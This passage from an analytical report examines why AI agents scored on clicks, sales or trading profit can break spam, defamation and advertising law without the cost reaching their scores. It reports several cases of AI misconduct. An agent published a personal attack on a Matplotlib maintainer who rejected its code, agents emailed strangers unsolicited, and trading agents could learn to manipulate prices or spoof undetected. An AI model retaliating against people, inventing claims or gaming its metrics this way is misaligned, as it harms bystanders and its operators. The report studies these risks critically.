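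Justice Madsen dissented, noting that many people in 1998 paid for internet access by the minute and arguing that the legislature wanted to stop advertisements disguised as other mail. On her reading, "ends tonight" would fall outside the Act because nobody could mistake it for a personal message. A sales email with the subject line "Re: our conversation", sent to someone the firm has never spoken to, would probably break the Act on either reading.

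The court did not decide whether Old Navy's subject lines were misleading. After the court gave its answer, Old Navy asked the federal court to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington Court Expands Liability for Misleading Retail Emails*.

Other retailers soon faced similar claims. Cooley's *Washington's CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026) reports more than 100 lawsuits under the Act in the year after the decision, compared with eight in the previous two decades. Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) puts the number of class actions at nearly 200 by June 2026. Morgan Lewis defends retailers in these cases and has an interest in describing the law as harsh, but the increase is too large for framing to explain. A retailer that had used "last chance" subject lines for twenty years without trouble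 had very little evidence in its own records that they could suddenly become expensive.

The Washington State Legislature then narrowed the law. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) cuts the damages from $500 to $100 and makes a sender liable for a subject line only if it knew that the line was false or misleading, or if "objective circumstances" fairly imply that it knew. The change applies to lawsuits filed from 11 June 2026, including those over older emails. Morgan Lewis calculates that one campaign to half a million residents could still expose a sender to $50 million in damages, although no court has settled whether plaintiffs can claim for every email to every recipient.

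The new test also depends on what an operator knows, but that is easier to prove than intent under the spoofing law. If an agent has sent "ends tonight" every Thursday for three months while the shop's price stayed the same, a court could infer knowledge from the price history and the log of sent emails, even if nobody at the shop had noticed. The shop therefore gains less by not looking at those records. Morgan Lewis advises firms to keep evidence that each claim had a factual basis when they sent it. An agent that chooses subject lines by open rate won't produce that evidence unless someone designs it to.

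### AI Village's thank-you emails

Outreach can damage a reputation without breaking any law. Since April 2025, the non-profit Sage has run AI Village, a public experiment that gives a group of AI agents computers, email accounts and broad goals. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes the project's own account of two weeks in which agents running on several of Anthropic's Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably never reached anyone.

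On 25 December 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Willison used the project's public logs to reconstruct what one of them did. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub, which reveals the contributor's email address. It emailed him six paragraphs of praise and checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. Then it recorded the third act of kindness as complete and began looking for a fourth recipient.

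The email made Pike furious, and he said so in a public post that programmers discussed widely. The email counted as a success by the agent's measure, which was whether the message was sent.

CAN-SPAM probably did not apply, since the message advertised nothing, so the harm was almost purely reputational. Some of it fell on Anthropic, which was not running the experiment. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who were angry with the company.

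Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the team had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted and that the team should probably have changed the prompt sooner. Willison wants a person to decide whether an agent contacts a stranger. He concedes that taking away the agents' email accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with a browser could open a new one.

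A sales agent that found addresses the same way would create more legal risk. The FTC lists harvesting email addresses among the practices that can lead to criminal penalties under CAN-SPAM. Collecting thousands of programmers' addresses from GitHub to sell software could well count as harvesting, though looking up a single address hardly would.

### Losing access to inboxes and platforms

Email providers such as Gmail and Outlook decide whether a message reaches the inbox partly by the sender's reputation. They look at how often earlier mail from the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) bounced, was reported as spam or was opened. An agent that guesses addresses or keeps writing to uninterested people causes more bounces and spam reports and lowers the share of messages opened. The provider may then send the firm's messages to the spam folder, usually without telling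 the firm.

Unsolicited outreach can also harm mail that the agent did not send. For example, a firm might send 2,000 invoices a month from the same domain as its sales emails. Its agent increases the number of sales emails from 10,000 to 100,000, and monthly replies rise from 150 to 900. If the domain's reputation then falls and one invoice in five goes to spam, 400 customers may pay late. The agent's score would include the extra replies but not the late payments, which would appear in the accounts department's records. Using a separate domain for sales emails would protect the invoices, but the sales emails could still stop arriving. Phone carriers can similarly label or slow down calls from a number they suspect is used for spam.

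An agent can lose its access to a social network entirely. A Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned* describes Kyle Law, an AI agent that served as chief executive of the start-up HurumoAI. The agent did well on LinkedIn until the platform banned it.

Platforms also make mistakes and reverse their decisions. Semafor reports that LinkedIn removed a user's posts about a job-search bot, sending him 26 identical notices, then restored the posts and apologised within an hour. LinkedIn later restricted his account for repeatedly sharing content that gave people access to automation tools. If a platform applies its rules this unevenly, an operator can't easily estimate the chance of a ban from the published rules.

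In the best-known recent case, LinkedIn restricted Artisan, a start-up that sells an AI sales agent. LeadGenius, itself a vendor of sales services, places this in a campaign against automated outreach, along with LinkedIn's removal of the company pages of Apollo.io and Seamless.ai and its lawsuit against Proxycurl, which shut down. But LinkedIn's reported objections to Artisan were about scraped data and the use of LinkedIn's name, not unwanted messages from the agent, so the case is weaker evidence about spam than it first appears. An operator could therefore lose access to a platform even if every recipient welcomed its messages.

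## When does published content become defamatory or misleading in law?

A false statement can be defamatory if it damages the reputation of someone readers can identify. Under consumer law, a claim is misleading if it is likely to deceive people about something that affects what they buy. An operator can be liable under either for a sentence that nobody at the firm wrote or read. The risk of liability depends largely on whether the law requires fault. American defamation law requires it, English law generally doesn't, and German courts don't when the plaintiff only wants the statement stopped.

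### What the plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. Courts presume harm from some accusations, such as those of serious crime. Pure opinion is safe because nobody can prove it false. For example, a publisher can call a councillor a disgrace, but risks a lawsuit by writing that she took a bribe.

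The required degree of fault depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that a reasonable publisher would have acted differently. A public official or public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, regardless of any spite. The Supreme Court introduced this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of officials from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

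| | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proves truth or falsity? | Usually the plaintiff | The publisher | The publisher, if the claim seriously damages reputation |
| Is fault necessary? | Yes: negligence or actual malice | No | Not for an injunction, but yes for damages |
| What harm is necessary? | Actual harm, unless the court presumes it | Serious harm to reputation; for a business, serious financial loss | Harm that outweighs the publisher's right to free expression |

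An English publisher can also defend a false statement by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. An operator whose agent published an article without review would struggle with this defence, because nobody at the firm would have held any belief about the article.

### Fault when nobody read the sentence

Negligence is the easier standard to apply to an agent, because a court can examine how the operator set up and ran it. The court can ask whether anyone tested how often the agent's articles were wrong, whether a person reviewed stories that accused someone of a crime, and whether the operator answered complaints. An operator can be careless in these ways without having seen the article in dispute.

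Actual malice is harder to prove because it concerns what a person knew or suspected. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper printed an advertisement with errors that its own earlier stories would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that having those stories on file did not prove actual malice, because the plaintiff had to show it in the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. An agent's operator might likewise have the correct facts in a database without anyone knowing that an article contradicts them.

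As with spoofing, this gives an operator some reason not to check whether its content is true. American courts have limited that advantage by holding that deliberate avoidance of the truth can prove actual malice, although a failure to investigate does not prove it by itself. An operator who switched off a fact-checking step because it blocked too many popular stories would be in a weak position.

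A complaint can also give the operator knowledge it lacked. But courts generally judge actual malice by the publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, so a complaint matters most if the system repeats the accusation. A chatbot may do so whenever someone asks the same question, and a publishing agent might do so in a follow-up story.

Section 230 is the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI defamation since 2023, thinks it does not protect an AI company whose program invents an accusation. He argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the law covers information provided by someone else, whereas the company has helped to create the accusation. His argument seems to apply equally to an operator whose agent writes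 its own articles, though it would not apply to an agent that merely hosts readers' comments.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no connection with the lawsuit, and sued OpenAI in Georgia.

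The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, it granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. The law firm Haynes Boone describes three independent grounds:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and the answer contained contradictions. Riehl doubted it and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
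- Walters had no evidence of negligence. The court also treated him as a public figure on this subject and found no actual malice, partly because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors.
- Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, so he could not recover damages.

Little of this ruling would protect the operator of a publishing agent. Readers of a news site expect facts, and few of them would investigate an accusation as Riehl did. The finding on negligence would help only an operator that had also tried to prevent errors. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce mistaken output. An operator that has measured only clicks would have no comparable evidence. The ruling is also one trial court's view of an unusual case, in which the only recipient was a sceptical journalist.

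### The Munich injunction against Google

German law gave two publishing companies a faster remedy. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with *Betrugsmasche* ("fraud scheme"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, began with confirmation that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then listed features of the supposed fraud and what readers could do about it. Its first cited source was a law firm's article that had nothing to do with the publisher.

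The publishing house and its subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so their lawyers resubmitted it through an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. In its judgment of 28 May in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the companies wanted.

The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement. It summarised the search results in new words and a new structure, and it linked the publishers to dubious companies though none of the cited pages did. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. Under German law, someone who directly causes such an infringement can face an injunction even without being at fault.

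Google wanted the more lenient treatment that German courts give search engines, which normally have to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Courts had justified this leniency by saying that search engines are needed to make the internet usable. The judges in this case replied that people can find information without an AI summary. They added that there would be a gap in the law if Google were not responsible, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites for an accusation that none of them had made.

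Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. A self-contained false statement on the front page can be unlawful even if the article would correct it. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This reasoning matters for publishing agents that test headlines, since a correct article might not excuse a false headline.

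Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects strongly. The court gave these less protection because they rested on false facts and, coming from an algorithm, did not express anyone's convictions. It regarded the overview mainly as a business activity.

By the time of the judgment, Google's overview had changed and was warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The operator of a publishing agent could have the same difficulty even after deleting an article, because it is hard to guarantee that a language model will never repeat the accusation.

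The publishers lost on two points. They could not stop the claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and they had not shown it to be false. They also could not stop the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which the overview did not state. Readers might infer it, but German courts prohibit an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and the text forces that conclusion on the reader. In the earlier example of an article that reports a treasurer's resignation and then the discovery of missing money, the treasurer would have to show that readers could hardly avoid concluding that he took it.

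The injunction awards no damages, but Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal and has called the decision "not yet final".

A Frankfurt court reached a different result on different facts in September 2025, when it rejected surgeons' complaint about a Google AI Overview on a medical procedure. PPC Land reports that the court found the text accurate when read in full, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the German approach depends on whether users understand the output as the provider's own statement. Readers would normally understand an article that an agent publishes on its operator's website as the operator's own statement.

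### Two American lawsuits still open

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, child abuse and other crimes. Google does not claim that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his lawsuit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

The court's refusal to dismiss the case is a weak sign that Starbuck will win, because Delaware courts let a case proceed if the alleged facts are conceivable, a lower standard than federal courts apply. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from the AI itself. Google objected that he could not call the system unreliable and then rely on its output. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed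 Him* (2026), the judge answered that the figure might be right and that she could not reject it before seeing evidence.

She also declined to follow *Walters* at this stage. The Georgia court had decided that case after examining the evidence, and under Delaware law a statement can be defamatory even if the recipient doesn't believe it. She left Google's disclaimers for later because nobody had yet shown which users saw which warning.

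If the court treats Starbuck as a public figure, which seems likely, he will have to prove actual malice. According to Bloomberg Law, he says he alerted Google and it took no corrective action. Evidence that Google knew about the accusations and let its chatbots keep producing them would help him considerably. He had previously sued Meta over similar statements. They settled in August 2025, and Meta then took him on as an adviser on its AI.

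Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has stronger evidence of financial harm. In September 2024, its executives found that Google was showing people a false AI-generated claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. Google's summary cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River.

Wolf River sued on 11 March 2025. PPC Land lists contracts that the company says it lost that month because customers had read the claims:

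| Date | Customer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Buyer of a solar system | $39,680 |
| 5 March | Buyer of a larger solar system | $150,000 |
| 11 March | Non-profit organisation | $174,044 |

The documented cancellations total about $388,000. Wolf River estimates that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 and is seeking more than $110 million in damages, so these cancellations account for about a third of one per cent of its claim. It would have to prove the rest with less direct evidence, such as a fall in sales that the false claims could explain. Wolf River has an advantage over Starbuck in proving fault, because a private company normally needs to show only negligence. Google says it acted quickly to fix the problem, but a search in November 2025 still produced the invented lawsuit.

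No court has decided whether Google defamed Wolf River, and the parties have spent much of the time since 2025 disputing which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had acted too late, because a letter served with the complaint in March 2025 had already put the damages at $24.7 million (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

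All four cases concern chatbots or search summaries that answered someone's question, so we can't infer from them how a court would treat an agent scored on attracting readers. The operator of such an agent could be easier to sue. Experiments have found that optimising language models for engagement can increase disinformation, and an operator that knew this and tested only for clicks would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. No court in these cases has had to consider that argument.

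A lawsuit in Ireland comes closer to automated publishing. An Indian news outlet used a chatbot to produce an article falsely reporting that someone was on trial for sexual misconduct. The article, which Microsoft's news portal MSN displayed, carried a photograph of the broadcaster Dave Fanning, who sued the outlet and Microsoft. Because this was a finished article with an ordinary news audience, the defendants can't easily argue that readers understood it as unverified chatbot output.

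### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate agents on their own computers. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, and the change was meant to make the library slightly faster. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

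The agent then posted a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, quotes the agent's comment accompanying the link, which included "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later published an apology, but left the article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

In Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator, who eventually came forward anonymously, says they told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept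 running for six days after the attack.

The operator's published instructions are fairly tame and do not call for retaliation. They describe the agent as a "scientific programming God", tell it not to back down when it is right, and encourage strong opinions and free speech, but they also tell it not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the instruction file, and the operator does not know when some of the lines appeared.

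Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence for autonomy is an activity record he compiled, which shows the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. But the operator could still have given a single instruction at the right moment. Because the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify their account or the agent's instructions, and Willison notes that prompting an agent to do this would be trivial.

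It's unclear whether the article was legally defamatory. "Gatekeeping" and "prejudice" look like opinions, but Shambaugh says the agent's posts also contained obviously made-up facts. If one of those harmed his reputation, the operator's account would help him show negligence, because it describes an agent that could publish posts about named people without anyone checking them. He would still need to identify the operator to collect damages.

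The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Its statement drew more than 1,300 comments. The error damaged Ars Technica's reputation within days, while the agent's operator could apologise anonymously.

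A ban like the one LinkedIn imposed on the AI agent Kyle Law would also have done little harm to Rathbun's operator, since an anonymous operator that doesn't depend on an audience can open another account.

### A claim that gains clicks as it becomes false

Advertising law covers many false claims that damage nobody's reputation. Suppose a company sells an air purifier that removed 90% of the pollen from a small test chamber in an hour. Its agent tries three versions of an advertisement, each shown a million times:

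| Claim | Click-through rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| "Removed 90% of pollen from a test chamber in one hour" | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| "Removes 90% of pollen in one hour" | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| "Removes 90% of pollen from your home in one hour" | 2.2% | 22,000 |

The first claim is true. The second leaves out the chamber, so many readers will assume the result applies to an ordinary room. The third is false because a home contains far more air than the purifier can clean in an hour. Together, the small edits double the clicks.

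Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the chamber test does not provide one for a claim about homes.

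If the words "from your home" raised clicks by almost half in the company's tests, the FTC could use that result against the company as evidence that the false detail affected consumers' choices. A larger increase in clicks would be stronger evidence.

A first violation of Section 5 may cost the company little, because the FTC normally can't fine a company for it and instead seeks an order to stop. If the company disobeys the order, the FTC can pursue civil penalties, with the same maximum per violation as for unlawful emails. In 2021, the Supreme Court also barred the agency from using one of its main court powers to recover consumers' money. State authorities and competitors can bring their own cases, so the total cost may be higher.

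An FTC rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product, whether a person or an AI writes them. The FTC can seek civil penalties even for a first violation if the business knew it was breaking the rule, or if objective circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The rule also prohibits buying fake followers or views to misrepresent influence for commercial purposes, when the buyer knew or should have known they were fake. An agent with a budget and an engagement target could easily judge such a purchase worthwhile.

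Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. If the purifier company had annual sales of £20 million, the maximum fine would be £2 million, however little it had earned from the misleading advertisement. British law also bans fake reviews and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent fake ones.

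Some false content falls outside both defamation and consumer law. Suppose a news-writing agent invents a discovery of ancient ruins under a lake, and the story attracts 500,000 readers. The story contains no accusation and isn't used to sell a product, so perhaps no one has a claim against the publisher. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably protect it as well. The operator might lose only the readers who learn that the story is false and don't come back.

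## Why do legal and reputational losses rarely reach the score?

A violation lowers an agent's score only if someone notices it, works out who is responsible and brings a claim. The operator then has to pay, and count the payment against the agent's results while it is still judging the agent by them. Any of these steps can fail, and the evidence suggests that most violations go unnoticed.

### The gain and the expected penalty

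Economists often analyse lawbreaking as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. Let g be the gain from the offence, p the probability that the offender is punished, and F the penalty. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the offence is worthwhile when

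g > pF

People who dislike risk need a larger gain than this, and people who enjoy risk will accept a smaller one.

The gain usually comes at once and the penalty years later, when it costs the offender less because they have had the use of the money in the meantime. If money earns a return of r a year and the penalty arrives after T years, the comparison becomes

g > pF / (1 + r)^T

An operator usually knows g fairly well. The evidence on p and T is patchy and none of it concerns software agents, but it suggests that the probability p is low and the delay T is long.

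### Low odds of detection

Nobody can count undetected violations directly, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate them. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

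Suppose fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other firms, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients. Then

p = (share of other firms caught) / (share of former Andersen clients caught)

If 1% of other firms and 3% of former Andersen clients were caught, for example, that would imply that one fraud in three is caught under normal scrutiny. The best estimate for 2,757 large companies was similar, at 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Different measures of fraud gave estimates between 29% and 52%.

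The true share is probably lower, since some frauds at Andersen's former clients presumably stayed hidden too. The cases are also alleged frauds, and courts never tested most of them. Eight measures from the years before the scandal showed no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies.

Small operators may be even less likely to be caught. For frauds that led to class actions, the estimated chance of being caught was 47% at large firms but 29% at smaller ones, probably because suing a small company doesn't pay enough to attract lawyers. Lawyers have even less to gain from suing someone who runs one trading agent from home.

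A single act of market manipulation seems far less likely to be detected and prosecuted. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2012), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, studied traders who buy or sell aggressively at the end of the day to move a share's closing price. They estimate that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices, and that 308 to 326 instances go undetected or unprosecuted for each one that regulators prosecute. That puts p at about 0.3%. The figure depends heavily on a statistical model that uses prosecuted cases to infer what manipulation looks like and how detection works, then estimates how much similar trading regulators missed.

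The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of about 100, partly because one counts corporate frauds, which can last for years, and the other counts instances of closing-price manipulation, which last a day. If each day carried an independent chance of prosecution, an agent that manipulated the close on all 250 trading days of a year would have roughly a 54% chance of being prosecuted at least once.

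An agent's chances of being caught on different days probably aren't independent. Exchanges' surveillance systems raise alerts when prices or volumes look unusual, so an agent whose trades stay below the alert threshold on Monday will probably stay below it on Tuesday. But once regulators catch a trader, they can search the trader's records and find instances that triggered no alert. An agent could run for a long time without any penalty and then incur one for everything at once.

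### Delay beyond the evaluation period

Legal time limits roughly show how late a claim can arrive. Under the United States Code's *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021), the government generally has five years from the date a claim first arises to start an action for a civil penalty. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's attempts to extend or avoid this limit in 2013 and 2017, according to Rauh and Rauh in *Business Law Today*.

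Payment can come much later than the start of a case. In a dispute over energy trades by the company Vitol, the Ninth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, described how the federal energy regulator first decides on a penalty through its own administrative process and then has to sue in a district court to enforce it. JPMorgan's 2020 settlement over spoofing covered orders that went back to 2008.

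People have four years to sue over an unlawful call, but that period pauses for members of a proposed class action while the court decides whether to allow it. According to Burr & Forman's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Addresses TCPA* (2013), the period resumes when the court first refuses. If that decision takes two years, a member could still sue individually almost six years after the call.

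Defamation claims have a shorter deadline. In England, *Part I Ordinary Time Limits for Different Classes of Action* of the Limitation Act 1980 gives a claimant one year to sue, though a court can set the limit aside if it considers that fair.

Operators judge agents over much shorter periods. The cryptocurrency tournament described earlier lasted 21 days, and Meta's test of its advertising model lasted ten weeks. Even England's one-year limit is about five times as long as Meta's test, and the American limit on civil penalties is 87 times as long as the tournament. Claims can arrive well before the deadline, but claimants first have to discover the violation and gather evidence.

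A long enough delay can remove the penalty, because a regulator that discovers a six-year-old violation will usually be too late to seek a civil penalty. The study of Andersen's clients also suggests that many hidden frauds never come out. If other firms' frauds had merely been slower to surface, those firms should have had more frauds revealed over the next few years than Andersen's former clients did, but Dyck and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in 2004–2006.

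### A worked case

Suppose a firm's trading agent learns to manipulate closing prices, which adds $200,000 to its profit in a year. If a regulator proves the manipulation, the firm will pay $1.5 million after four years. Suppose also that the chance of proof is one in three, a figure borrowed from the corporate-fraud estimate, and that the firm's money earns 8% a year.

| | Calculation | Amount |
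|---|---|---|
| Gain (g) | | $200,000 |
| Expected penalty (pF) | ⅓ × $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Expected penalty in today's money | $500,000 / 1.08⁴ | $367,500 |
| Firm's expected result | $200,000 − $367,500 | −$167,500 |
| **Change in the agent's score after one year** | | **+$200,000** |

The manipulation is a bad bargain for the firm, but the agent's account shows only the gain. The penalty can lower the score only if it arrives before the evaluation ends and the firm charges it to the agent. Let w be the chance that a penalty, if there is one, meets both conditions. The expected change in the score is then

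g − w × pF

In this example w is zero because the penalty takes four years and the evaluation lasts one. Honest trading would score higher only if w rose above g/(pF), which is 40%.

Low detection can also make manipulation profitable for the firm as well as good for the agent's score. If the chance of a penalty were 10% instead of one in three, its expected cost in today's money would be about $110,000, less than the firm would gain from the manipulation. The break-even chance is about 18%. Below that, only more enforcement or larger penalties would help, because manipulation would still be profitable even if the accounting included the expected penalty.

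Becker points out that if offenders respond only to the product pF, society can save on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. More severe penalties might deter an operator who knows the law and calculates the expected penalty. They have no direct effect on an agent trained on a one-year score, because w stays at zero however large the fine. Even an operator that waited five years and charged every penalty to the responsible agent would see no penalty in most cases, since fewer offenders would be caught.

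### The wrong account

A penalty can arrive in time and still not affect the score because someone else in the firm pays it. Suppose a marketing department runs a voice agent and measures it by sales minus the cost of calls. A recipient sues in the second month. The legal department hires outside lawyers from its own budget and settles in the fifth month, and an insurer covers part of the bill. None of these costs appear in the marketing department's figures for the year.

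Managers in firms may also bear little of the loss they cause. Dyck and colleagues note that managers who own a small part of a company may be willing to break the law even when the cost to the company exceeds the benefit. A manager with 1% of the shares bears 1% of a fine, but may keep a whole bonus. However, a manager can worry about being fired or prosecuted, and an agent trained only on sales has nothing comparable in its objective. Scoring the agent on the profit of the whole business would reduce the problem.

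### Tracing a loss to an action

Even if the legal department passes on the bill, the operator still has to work out which actions caused it, and a single penalty can cover years of trading. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) reports that the CFTC fined Merrill Lynch Commodities $25 million in 2019 for spoofing and manipulation over six years.

If a firm with such a fine had placed 10 million orders in that time, including 100,000 spoofs, spreading the fine evenly would add $2.50 to the cost of each order, honest or not. That would make trading less attractive in general, but a spoof would keep its whole advantage over an honest order. To discourage spoofing in particular, the firm would have to identify the spoofs and charge $250 to each one.

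Outsiders may not be able to help identify which agent caused a loss. According to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers to guarantee their trades, mainly sees which broker handled a trade. If five clients' agents use the same broker, the clearing house receives their activity mixed together. When a penalty arrives after several years, the firm has probably retrained or replaced the agent, so the penalty may not clearly belong to any current policy.

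Reputational losses are harder to trace because they don't come with a list of violations. If a shop's sales fall by 3% in the month after its agent sends misleading emails, the cause could be the emails, a competitor's discount or warm weather.

### Harm to people outside the transaction

An agent's records cover the people it deals with, but its actions can harm others. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš point out that investment funds and many financial contracts use closing prices, so manipulating those prices affects people who never trade with the manipulator.

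For example, an agent buys enough of a share in the last minutes of trading to raise its closing price from $20.00 to $20.40. The share makes up a tenth of a fund's assets, so the fund's value that evening is 0.2% too high. Someone who invests $10,000 at that value overpays by about $20. The agent's trading log does not record her overpayment, and to discover it she would have to investigate an odd price movement in one of the fund's many holdings.

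She also can't punish the trading firm by taking her business elsewhere, since she was never its customer. Thousands of savers could each lose $20 while the firm keeps all its clients.

### Silence from the people harmed

Even direct victims often do not complain. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used FTC-sponsored surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that victims complained to someone other than family or friends in about 45% of cases. They complained to the seller or manufacturer in 30% of cases, and to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints) in 4.8%. At these rates, a fraud with 10,000 victims would produce about 3,000 complaints to the business and fewer than 500 to the bodies most likely to warn others about it.

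The number of complaints that reach the authorities can be even lower. In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, Raval compared the number of victims with the number of complaints in four law-enforcement cases and found several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims in each.

Victims can have good reason not to complain. Grosz and Raval suggest that complaining may do little for the victim, while much of the benefit goes to other people, who learn about the fraud or gain from enforcement. Someone who lost $30 to a misleading advertisement may not think a complaint is worth an hour of paperwork.

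### The harms that do reach the data

Operators record some harm quickly. Recipients unsubscribe, buyers demand refunds, platforms close accounts, and a spoofer sometimes ends up with shares it didn't want. These events can lower a score within days, so agents do get some feedback on misconduct. How useful that feedback is depends on what it measures.

When another trader takes a spoofer's deceptive order, the resulting loss reflects the risk to the spoofer. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* models this risk as the probability q that the order is taken. Suppose a spoof earns $30 when it works, but one attempt in 100 ends in a fill that costs $600. The average attempt earns $23.70. If the agent learns to cancel sooner and halves the number of fills, the average rises to $26.85. The agent has learned to spoof more carefully, but the traders it misleads are no better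 off. The risk of a fill evidently doesn't discourage spoofing altogether, since Byrd cites a survey of the economic literature that found the practice profitable.

Unsubscribes are more useful because they show that recipients dislike the messages, and subtracting them from an agent's score would probably make it pester people less. But they reveal little about whether recipients consented or whether the messages are true. A Canadian who enjoys an email she never agreed to receive won't unsubscribe, although sending it may have been unlawful. A false claim about a discount may even reduce unsubscribes while people believe it.

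Refunds come closest to meeting the conditions in the worked case. About 12% of the fraud victims in Anderson's surveys complained to a bank, card company or other payment service, which can sometimes reverse the payment. If the agent's score counts sales after refunds, the loss counts against that agent within weeks and can be traced to a particular sale.

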